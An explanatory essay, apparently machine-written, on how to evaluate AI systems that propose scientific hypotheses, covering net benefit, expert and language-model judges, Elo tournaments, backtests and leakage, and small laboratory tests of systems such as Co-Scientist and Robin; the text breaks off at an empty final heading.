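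Ordinary net benefit assumes that people can act on every positive prediction. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) call the net benefit that remains when capacity is limited the *realized net benefit*, and calculate it for cases such as a hospital with three free intensive-care beds. Converting surgical beds to intensive-care beds for the patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm.

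A limit on how many hypotheses people can investigate matters more the more often they reach it. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) simulated a program at Stanford Hospital that identifies patients likely to die within a year, so that doctors can talk to them about the care they want. The ward admitted about nine patients a day. Doctors would achieve just under half of the greatest possible benefit if they had time for one conversation a day, and nearly all of it if they had time for five, because there were rarely more than three patients who needed the conversation on the same day.

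When the simulation allowed three conversations a day and some patients declined or went home before the conversation was complete, about two-thirds of the benefit remained. Following up the missed patients after discharge, with success in half the cases, raised this to about three-quarters. At every starting capacity, this follow-up helped more than adding one more conversation a day on the ward.

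### What people would have found anyway

Suppose people would confirm 5 hypotheses if they used their 20 checks on their own ideas. The *added value* of a system is what people achieve with it minus what they would have achieved without it, so A adds 1 confirmed hypothesis and B adds 7.

The enrichment factor makes B look better because it compares B with random picks from B's own list. B finds six times as many as random picking but only 2.4 times as many as the people. The first Epic sepsis model also added less at Michigan than its count of true alerts suggests, because staff had already treated most of the septic patients it flagged.

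A list's value also depends on how much it overlaps with what people would have found without it. If four of B's 12 are among the five that people would have found, then people who switch entirely to B's list gain eight new finds and lose one. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) includes algorithms that favour discoveries scientists would probably not make by themselves. Such a system could have lower precision than one that imitates scientists and still add more new finds.

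Confirmed hypotheses also differ in value. Suppose B's 12 consist of 10 minor ones worth 1 point each and 2 major ones worth 10 each, for a total of 30, and the people's 5 consist of 2 minor and 3 major ones, for a total of 32. By this measure, B slightly reduces what people achieve, although it more than doubles the number of confirmed hypotheses. The totals would be equal if a major hypothesis were worth 8 minor ones, and B's would be higher if it were worth less.

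Using both lists may be better. If the people made all five of their finds in their first ten checks, they could spend the other ten on hypotheses from B's top 20. This would add about half of B's 30 points, for a total of about 47 if the finds don't overlap.

### When one success is enough

A hospital wants to find every septic patient, but a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product needs only one that works. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows that the rule for deciding what to check first is different in the second case.

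In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, Alpha alone is worth 55.5 and Omega alone only 19.7. Even so, the company should develop Omega first, because if Omega succeeds it never has to pay for Alpha, and if Omega fails, Alpha is still available. Starting with Omega is worth only slightly more than starting with Alpha (56.3 against 55.9), but this order contradicts the usual advice to start with the project that has the best expected return.

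Weitzman concluded that options with a low probability of success and a high payoff should often be checked early. If every success is worth the same, his rule simplifies to checking hypotheses in order of probability of success per pound spent, starting with the highest. He warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions that the options are independent, that people check them one at a time, and that there is no fixed deadline.

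*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) applies this approach to AI that ranks hypotheses. A researcher works down the ranking and stops at the first success, or when the next hypothesis is too unlikely to justify its test. If tests take too long to run one after another, the researcher has to run them all at once, and each extra test adds less value because one of the others may succeed anyway. If each hypothesis has a 60% chance of success, the first test adds 60% of the prize, the second 24%, the third about 10% and the fourth about 4%. If a test costs 5% of the prize, three are worth running. Once one of B's hypotheses had succeeded, the other eleven true ones in its top 20 would be worth very little to this researcher, though a hospital would want all twelve.

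### Duplicates and shared assumptions

If four of B's 12 confirmed hypotheses merely reword the other eight, B has made eight discoveries and wasted four checks. *MADE* (2026), a set of simulated searches for new materials, therefore counts a material as a discovery only if it is new, unique, and stable or nearly stable.

Hypotheses that are worded differently may still depend on the same idea. Suppose ten drug proposals all assume that a certain protein drives a disease. The assumption has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each drug has a 60% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none of them works. Each drug then has a 30% chance overall, and ten tests give three successes on average, the same as for ten unrelated proposals at 30% each. But the chance that all ten fail is about 50%, compared with about 3% for the unrelated proposals.

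Scoring each proposal separately can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, makes this point about research programmes in which every project looks plausible. He recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work.

Another approach is to give less credit for each additional find of the same kind. Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, build this into the score that their search method maximises. For example, if the finds in one family were worth the square root of their number, 12 finds in one family would be worth about 3.5, and four in each of three families would be worth 6. This isn't always appropriate, since 12 patients with sepsis should count as 12 even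 if they all have the same cause.

### What a failure is worth

A failed test also provides information. Suppose the team with ten proposals about the protein can make ten checks, and also has many unrelated proposals, each with a 20% chance of working. If the first protein drug fails, the chance that the assumption is right falls from 50% to 29%, and the chance that the next protein drug works falls from 30% to 17%, so an unrelated proposal now looks better.

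But the team should test another protein drug. If it works, the assumption is right and each remaining protein drug has a 60% chance, and this possibility outweighs the three-point difference in probability. The best plan is to give up on the protein if the first three drugs fail, which gives 3.6 successes on average. Switching if the first drug fails gives 3.2, testing all ten protein drugs regardless gives 3, and testing only unrelated proposals gives 2.

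The benefit of exploring unlikely hypotheses comes in later checks, so an evaluation that counts only one round of results will undervalue a system that explores them. Counting total yield over several rounds is safer.

*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) presents a method that makes this trade-off automatically for a fixed number of tests. The method did well on simulated and real data, but according to the paper, planning ahead can hurt if the underlying model is wrong. In the protein example, the second and third tests would be mostly wasted if the drugs rarely worked even when the assumption was right.

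In *MOOSE-Chem3*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) group chemistry hypotheses that work in similar ways, then use test results to rerank the untested ones. They developed the method with a simulator that assumes a hypothesis performs better the closer it is to the known right answer, apart from some noise. Real experiments may give less helpful signals. People also need to record failures in detail, because, as DeBardeleben notes, a negative result saves later work only if its conditions and uncertainty are recorded with it.

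### Can anybody know the value in advance?

Most of these measures require some idea of what a true hypothesis is worth, and in science this is often unclear until long after the test. Nobody choosing cancer drugs to study in 2010 would have given extra points to dabrafenib for protecting hearing. In the example, whether B beats the people depends on the weights of 1 and 10 points, which could be badly wrong.

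One argument for putting values on hypotheses is that people can't avoid doing it. A team that picks 20 of 400 has judged those 20 more worthwhile than the rest, even if it never wrote down a number. Vickers and colleagues make a similar argument about thresholds. If a model puts a patient's risk at 40% and no one can say whether that is high or low, the model can't help with the decision.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, point out that calculating net benefit requires only the ratio of gain to loss, which is easier to estimate than either amount. In the Stanford example, Jung and colleagues estimated that a conversation with a patient who needed it saved about $8,500 in later health spending, and an unnecessary one cost about $3,300. These estimates give a threshold of 28%, which would be the same if both amounts doubled. However, the gain and loss have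 to reflect the right outcomes. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations are meant to give patients the care they want, which spending does not capture.

Evaluators can also try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. When Jung and colleagues raised or lowered each of their cost estimates by 10%, the lowest expected cost per patient ranged from $15,800 to $19,300.

These replies are convincing for sepsis and security alerts, where similar decisions recur every day and people can learn how much harm a miss does. They are weaker for research, where one find may be worth a thousand others and nobody knows which. The range of plausible weights will then often include the weight at which the decision changes, which is 8 for B and the people. The evaluator can report that weight, list minor and major finds separately, and let readers decide whether a major find is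 worth more than eight minor ones.

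## Can expert ratings or AI judges stand in for investigation?

Evaluators can calculate precision and yield at capacity only for hypotheses that somebody has investigated, and in research one investigation can take months. They therefore often ask experts to rate the hypotheses, ask a language model to judge them, or rank them in a tournament. They may also run a *backtest*, which checks whether a system can produce results that researchers published after its training data ends. These substitutes are useful only if they predict what an investigation would find.

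### Ratings before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already rated. The ideas came from the group's earlier study of natural language processing. Human experts had written some, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the rest. All proposed new ways of prompting language models and were meant to be feasible within three months.

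Each participant named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the AI had produced it. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 19 of them with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives the average scores out of 10, before and after the work:

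| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure, which shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews for each idea, none of the final differences was significant. The human ideas did score significantly higher on everything except novelty when each of the 181 reviews was counted as separate evidence, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

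The reviewers' comments suggest why the AI ideas' scores fell further. Before the experiments, reviewers often scored an idea as if it would work. One called an AI idea worthy of any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards they could see, for example, that a method for making a model's replies more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also found faults they had rarely mentioned when they had only the proposal, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs.

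A smaller cause was that some AI ideas included plans that were too expensive. Six of the 24 proposed having people judge the results. One had impressed reviewers with its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusions. Careless work probably doesn't explain the fall. Researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 against 113), but reviewers rated both groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

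The most worrying result for triage is that the scores before and after the work were only weakly related. For the excitement of AI ideas, the relationship was moderately negative, but 24 ideas are too few to be confident of that. A laboratory that had used the experts' excitement ratings to choose among these AI proposals would have gained little from the ratings.

The study tested only one model, from 2024 and now several generations old, and only one kind of research, which takes few resources to try. Its "after" scores are still opinions, although the reviewers had results to base them on.

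### What scientists say they would pursue

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected far more ratings but ran no experiments. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate AI answers to the puzzles in their own papers. The answers came from 26 language models, which had received a description of each puzzle without the scientists' own hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable responses, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings. Each set scored one hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue it.

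The more a hypothesis resembled their own, the more willing the scientists were to pursue it. They also rated similar hypotheses as more feasible and probable, but less novel. Rated probability influenced their willingness about two and a half times as much as rated novelty.

Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis is an imperfect measure of an AI system's value. A hypothesis that resembles a scientist's own can get a high rating but add little, because the scientist might have tested it without the AI. The ratings also depend on who gives them. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the hypotheses, even though both groups rated the hypotheses' novelty, feasibility and probability about the same. All the participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so some of the senior scientists' reluctance may reflect their attitude to AI.

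Ratings also can't reveal what is missing from a list, because an expert who sees only the AI's hypotheses has no reason to notice the gap. In 0.8% of papers, the authors proposed that an expected effect was absent, and every model did so less often. In about nine out of ten of those cases, none of the models proposed such an absence.

### Language models as judges

A language model can score thousands of hypotheses for less than it costs to pay a few experts. Bao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the same rating scale as the scientists. The correlation between the models' scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. At that level, one set of scores accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

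The models rated nearly every hypothesis as fairly good, while the scientists rated weak ones harshly, so the models' ratings are little help in deciding which hypotheses to drop. The models also favored AI hypotheses, a preference that the scientists' ratings don't support. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36.

Researchers have also tried to measure novelty with simpler formulas, for instance by counting unusual word sequences or calculating how far a hypothesis is in meaning from earlier work. When Bao and colleagues used such formulas to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel, the accuracy was close to chance.

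Judging whether an experiment could test a hypothesis at all might be easier than judging novelty. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, gave 12 models 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with the results removed. They labelled each proposal sound or weak from the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the full paper. They tried ordinary instructions first, then strict ones that told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong. The last column is the likelihood ratio, the first share divided by the second:

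| Judge and instructions | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 92% | 74% | 1.2 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36% | 20% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 75% | 35% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 97% | 72% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66% | 28% | 2.4 |

Under ordinary instructions, approval by GPT-5.4 had a likelihood ratio of about two, similar to that of an alert from the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan. If one proposal in ten were sound, approval would raise the chance that a proposal was sound to about 19%. Strict instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

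Models are much better at catching gross errors. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and introduced severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiment. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions. It could be an inexpensive way to screen out proposals with glaring faults, as long as nobody treats its approval as evidence that a proposal is good.

Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, to measure how often a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements before finalising their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgements they reported strong confidence in. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree with these judgements 77% of the time, while Anthropic's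 Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 70%, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain that way. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

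Training a judge on expert ratings works better than simply asking a model to judge. Bao and colleagues turned their ratings into pairs of hypotheses and trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to give the preferred hypothesis in each pair a higher score. A model that learns to score outputs as people would is called a *reward model*. On pairs it had not seen, the biology version agreed with the scientist 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. Conference reviewers agreed with each other about which of two papers was better 61% of the time, though the comparison is loose because they were judging finished papers, not hypotheses. The reward model also learned the scientists' preference for familiar ideas from its training data.

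### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

Judges usually find it easier to say which of two hypotheses is better than to score each one. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, found that when an AI judge scored hypotheses from 1 to 5, at least 95% of its scores in scientific fields were 4 or higher. When the judge compared sets of hypotheses in pairs, the differences between the models that wrote them became clear.

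A tournament combines many such comparisons into one ranking, often with *Elo ratings*, which were invented for chess players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula gives A this chance of winning:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

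In Google's Co-Scientist, every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Suppose K is 32, a common choice in chess. When two new hypotheses are compared, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points to reach 1216 and the loser drops to 1184. If the winner is then compared with a hypothesis rated 1400, its chance of winning under the formula is 26%. A win would raise its rating by 24 points to 1240, while a loss would lower it by only 8.

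Each match moves rating points from the loser to the winner, so the average stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A tournament among a hundred false hypotheses would still have a winner with a high rating. The ratings also depend entirely on the judge, which in Co-Scientist runs on the same model, Gemini 2.0, as the agents that write the hypotheses. Those agents receive criticisms from the tournament, so ratings may rise over time partly because the hypotheses come to suit the judge.

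In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) checked the Elo ratings against GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as if it were a research goal, grouped the answers into bands of 50 Elo points, and counted how many in each band were correct. Because some questions are easier than others, they also had Gemini 2.0 answer each one 32 times as a baseline. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time.

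This shows that the ratings are not arbitrary, but it is weak evidence that they are reliable on open questions. Experts already knew the answers to GPQA questions, so a judge can recognise good reasoning because it fits established knowledge, whereas a new hypothesis may be valuable because it departs from that knowledge.

A judge's usefulness also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. Suppose a judge prefers a true hypothesis to a false one 80% of the time, and picks at random when both are true or both are false. If half of the hypotheses in a tournament are true, the winner of a random match is true 65% of the time. If only one in a hundred is true, the winner is true about 1.6% of the time. Running more matches improves these odds, unless the tournament contains no true hypotheses.

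Gottweis and colleagues also asked the experts who had set 11 research goals to rank the output of Co-Scientist and three other AI models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. It also had a higher Elo rating than the experts' own best guesses, but an AI judge decided the matches behind that rating. Bao and colleagues found that such judges favour AI hypotheses, so this result needs confirmation from people.

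Zhong and colleagues checked their AI judge against domain experts on a larger scale. They collected 988 cases from research papers, company accounts, computer outages and accident reports, removed the conclusions, and had models propose explanations or lines of inquiry from the rest. The experts and the AI judge each decided 1,500 comparisons. The resulting rankings of the models agreed closely overall (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.90) but much less in biomedicine (0.53).

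That is good evidence that an AI judge can rank *models*, because errors on individual hypotheses average out over many comparisons. Triage requires ranking individual hypotheses, so the errors don't average out. The tournament also included hypotheses that Zhong and colleagues had drawn from the finished reports. In accident investigations, the judge rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's hypotheses above those from the official reports. The judge scored how well the hypotheses used the available facts and how useful they looked, and a set of hypotheses can do well on both without containing the actual cause.

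### Testing systems on results they have not seen

A backtest scores a hypothesis against what researchers found, rather than by a judge's opinion of it. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) gave four models only the topic and research question of each of 45 recent materials papers and asked them to predict the findings. GPT-5 then split the predicted and real findings into separate claims and scored the match from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's predictions scored about 0.7. For a paper on treating plant fibres to strengthen a plastic, the model predicted the main effects correctly but added an optimum level of treatment that the paper had not reported.

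A score like that can be misleading if information about the result has reached the model, which is called *leakage*. The simplest case is a paper in the training data. This can happen even if the paper was officially published after training ended, because a preprint or conference submission may have been public for months. Lew and colleagues used papers from the previous six months and kept the models offline so they couldn't search for the answers. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv preprints, since developers routinely train language models on them. Ho and colleagues repeated their test with only 2026 conference papers and models whose training had ended earlier. The models approved 77% of weak proposals, close to the 74% in the full set, so leakage probably didn't explain their result.

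Tests for leakage can be wrong. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* included a check for papers that models had memorised. A reader commented that the check had flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised a paper from December 2025.

The research question can also reveal part of the answer. In *ProjectionBench*, GPT-5 wrote the questions after reading the full papers, so they may name the variables that turned out to matter. A scientist starting a project would have to choose those variables. Zhong and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks by having a second AI agent check each case for clues to the conclusion.

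Even a backtest with no leakage measures something closer to recall than to precision. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 hypotheses and ten of them match later papers. The other 990 may be false, true but untested, or tested by someone who never published the result. Journals prefer positive findings, so the published record contains little information about which hypotheses failed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) combines a backtest with expert review. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, which were then compared with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals that matched no human paper. This suggests that those proposals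 were mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

The reviewers in *IdeaTaste* also marked the AI proposals down most for expected success, which fits the fall in effectiveness that Si and colleagues saw. But the human work in the comparison had been finished and published, so it had already passed a filter that the AI proposals had not.

Evaluators can avoid both leakage and unknown outcomes by simulating the system that the hypotheses describe. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) did this for 300 tasks in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*. They took mechanisms from published papers, such as how a catalyst loses activity, wrote them as equations, and used the equations to generate results for the conditions recorded in real datasets. They also disguised the subject so that models couldn't rely on what they had read. An AI agent saw some of the results and wrote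 a hypothesis about the mechanism. A separate model, given only the hypothesis, then predicted whether a measurement would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced hypotheses that led to correct predictions 65% of the time on easy tasks and 51% on hard ones. A correct written description of the mechanism scored 88% and 83%, and a hypothesis from the wrong task scored about 40%. This test is the closest substitute for an investigation, because a hypothesis that merely sounds good will fail it. Its weakness is that the evaluators wrote the mechanism themselves and simplified it, while a real disease or material may behave in ways nobody thought to include.

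### Whether agreement with experts is the right target

Most of these methods treat a judge as good if it agrees with experts. The 61% agreement between conference reviewers shows why this is a problem. Suppose one paper in each pair is better, and each reviewer picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.61, which makes q about 73%. A perfect judge would then agree with any one reviewer only about 73% of the time, and a judge that always agreed with one reviewer would repeat that reviewer's mistakes and be wrong about 27% of the time.

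Asking more experts helps if their mistakes are independent. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three reviewers would be right about 83% of the time. But if all three prefer familiar ideas, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey did, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will make those mistakes look correct.

Experts also disagree because they have different information. Twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals in *SoundnessBench*, one researcher per proposal, without seeing any results. Going by the study's percentages, they rejected 50 of the 119 proposals whose full papers had satisfied the conference's reviewers. Some of these may have been poor plans that good results made look better, and others good plans that looked poor as proposals.

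TASTE dealt with disagreement among the experts through discussion and by keeping only confident judgements. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes the close calls, where better judgement would be most useful. When a model disagrees with the experts, the benchmark can't show which chose the better proposal, because somebody would have to carry out both to find out.

Citations are another possible target. *TastyBench* measures whether models can predict how quickly papers gather citations. The models did badly, but the benchmark's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

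Whether agreement with experts is the right target depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Scientists' willingness to pursue a system's suggestions is direct evidence of whether they will use them. Experts are also the right people to ask whether an experiment has an obvious flaw or whether a result would matter to their field. But their opinion on whether an untested hypothesis is true is only a forecast.

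Experts seem to know which of their forecasts to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts answered about 20% correctly, and the models between 14% and 26%. But experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they thought they could answer without running the experiment, and about 5% of the time on those they thought they couldn't. The models were right about 20% of the time even when they reported high confidence. A laboratory could therefore rely on its experts' forecasts when they consider the outcome predictable, accept that about one in five will be wrong, and run experiments only for the other questions.

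## What happened when AI hypotheses were tested?

Researchers have tested several sets of AI hypotheses in the laboratory. To interpret the results, a reader needs to know how many hypotheses the system produced, how many the researchers chose to test, and how many held up. The reader also needs to know what the test was and what the researchers compared the AI with.

### From proposal to result

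In the leukaemia study described earlier, oncologists chose five of the thirty drugs that Google's Co-Scientist ranked highest, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish.

A second study of Co-Scientist also tested a human expert's choices. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. The team asked Co-Scientist how changes in the packaging and chemical marking of DNA contribute to this scarring, and it suggested blocking three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist whose laboratory ran the study, chose two others from the literature. The team then tested drugs against all five targets on *organoids*, tiny clusters of human liver tissue grown from stem cells, which form scar tissue when exposed to a growth factor.

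Drugs against two of the AI's three targets prevented the scarring. The drug against the third did not, and it poisoned the cells. Neither of Peltz's choices worked. The team tried three drugs against one of the successful targets, so the AI succeeded four times out of five if we count drugs. Two out of three is the fairer count, because those three drugs block the same protein.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, suggested 30 existing drugs that might help retinal cells swallow debris, which they do less well in age-related blindness. Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five suggestions. Y-27632 looked promising, and Robin used the results to propose a second list. The team tested ten drugs from that list, and ripasudil did best. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* names another drug, KL001, as a second hit.

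A hit rate is hard to calculate from these results. The preprint gives doses for 21 compounds, but the two rounds account for only 16. One of the first five, a protein called MFGE8, was also the positive control, a treatment the researchers expected to work, so counting it as a successful AI hypothesis would be generous.

An older test used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked it for pairs of existing drugs that would harm breast cancer cells while sparing similar non-cancerous ones. Three of the first 12 pairs they tested beat the positive controls. After being given the results, GPT-4 proposed more pairs. In three of the next four tested, the two drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. That is an easier standard than beating the controls, so the rise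 from 3 of 12 to 3 of 4 is poor evidence that GPT-4 learned from the first round.

*Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that analyses datasets and reads papers for hours before writing a report. Its developers asked experts to mark 102 statements from such reports as supported, refuted or unsure. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. This probably favoured the system a little, since an ordinary reader would see only the unclear version. The experts marked 81 of the statements (79.4%) as supported.

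That percentage mostly measures whether Kosmos analysed data and read papers correctly. Experts supported 86% of its statements about data and 82% of its statements about the literature, but only 11 of its 19 interpretations (58%). The interpretations are the closest thing in the reports to new hypotheses.

| System and goal | Tested | Held up | Test | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 5 of 30 shortlisted | 3 | Leukaemia cells in a dish | 15% to 95% |
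| Co-Scientist, liver targets | 3 of 3 | 2 | Scarring in organoids | 9% to 99% |
| Peltz, liver targets | 2 of 2 | 0 | Scarring in organoids | 0% to 84% |
| Robin, retinal drugs | About 15 over two rounds | At least 3 | Uptake by retinal cells | Unclear |
| GPT-4, first round | 12 pairs | 3 | Breast cancer cells in a dish | 5% to 57% |
| Kosmos | 102 statements | 81 | Experts' checks | 70% to 87% |

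### How to read three out of five

The last column gives a *95% confidence interval*, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If each test succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k successes in n tests is:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Three successes in five tests are compatible with true success rates from about 15% to 95%. At a true rate of 15%, three or more successes would occur about 2.7% of the time, and at 95%, three or fewer would occur about 2.3% of the time. The results make it unlikely that nearly all of the oncologists' picks were useless, but they can't distinguish a poor source of drugs from an excellent one.

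If only 30% of the drugs oncologists would pick without AI inhibited leukaemia cells, a test of five of those drugs would still find three or more successes about 16% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a source with a 30% success rate and one with a 60% success rate, a laboratory would need to test about 42 drugs from each.

The liver comparison is even weaker evidence. If the AI and Peltz were equally good, and drugs against exactly two of the five targets were going to work, there would be a 3 in 10 chance that both of those targets were among the AI's three. So the result slightly favours the AI, and we would learn far more from ten more such contests than from further analysis of this one.

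Even these wide intervals assume that the tested hypotheses are a random sample of the ones the reader cares about. The oncologists picked their five drugs deliberately, so the interval applies only to drugs that Co-Scientist shortlists and these oncologists then choose, not to the other twenty-five. The Kosmos sample is larger, but several statements can come from one report and share its mistakes, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 70% to 87%.

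Selective publication can also inflate the hit rates reported from small tests. Suppose 20 laboratories each test five AI proposals, and the true success rate is 20%. The chance that at least one laboratory gets three or more successes is about 70%. If only that laboratory publishes, readers will see a hit rate of at least 60%.

### What the AI contributed and what people contributed

The leukaemia result can't show whether Co-Scientist or the oncologists deserve the credit. If 18 of the 30 shortlisted drugs would have worked, picking five at random would also have given three successes on average, so the oncologists' choices would have added nothing. If only 9 would have worked, random picks would have given 1.5 successes on average, so the oncologists would have doubled the hit rate. Testing a few randomly chosen drugs the oncologists passed over would help tell these explanations apart.

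Robin is a cleaner test of an AI's ranking because the researchers took its top five. But human judgement had already shaped the ranking. Experts compared pairs of Robin's proposals, and Ghareeb and colleagues used another language model to turn those preferences into instructions for the AI judge. The judge's top ten then shared an average of 7.25 drugs with the experts' top ten, compared with the 3.3 expected by chance if both were choosing from 30.

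The judge was also more consistent than the experts. When shown the same pair of hypotheses again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. Consistency is useful in a ranking, but it doesn't show that the choices are correct.

People made other choices that affected Robin's results. Robin proposed measuring how well cells swallow fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, as retinal cells do in the body, but the team used fluorescent beads instead because they were available. The team also told Robin's data-analysis agent in some detail how to separate live cells from debris and which statistical test to use.

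In the liver study, people chose the general subject before Co-Scientist proposed anything. That probably raised the success rate, since they had reason to think the subject was promising. The comparison may also have favoured the AI, because Peltz chose his two targets as alternatives to its three. If he would have picked one of the AI's successful targets himself, this design could not have given him credit for it. Two choices by one scientist are also a small sample of human judgement. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) says that he picked his targets for their notable presence in the fibrosis literature, which may not be how he would choose if his own funding depended on the result.

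People also disagree about whether the AI's ideas were new. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics saying of the drugs, "There is nothing new here." Guan and colleagues acknowledge that vorinostat, the cancer drug they found most promising, had already reduced liver scarring in rodents, but they call the earlier evidence very limited.

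O'Reilly's objection applies to the hit rate as well as to novelty, because a drug that has worked in rodents is more likely to work than a random one. But it doesn't fully explain the result, since one of Peltz's failed targets also had support from two mouse studies. Co-Scientist seems to have found a neglected lead in the literature, which is useful even if it isn't especially imaginative.

Robin's idea also had precedents. Its literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632, which blocks the same protein as ripasudil, helps retinal cells swallow material. Other researchers had suggested drugs of this class for a different form of the disease. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers accept that the discovery is not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

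These systems are built to favour ideas with existing support. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that most of the system's computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data. This should raise the share of hypotheses that are correct, but it also makes it more likely that a human expert would have had the same idea.

### From a dish to a patient

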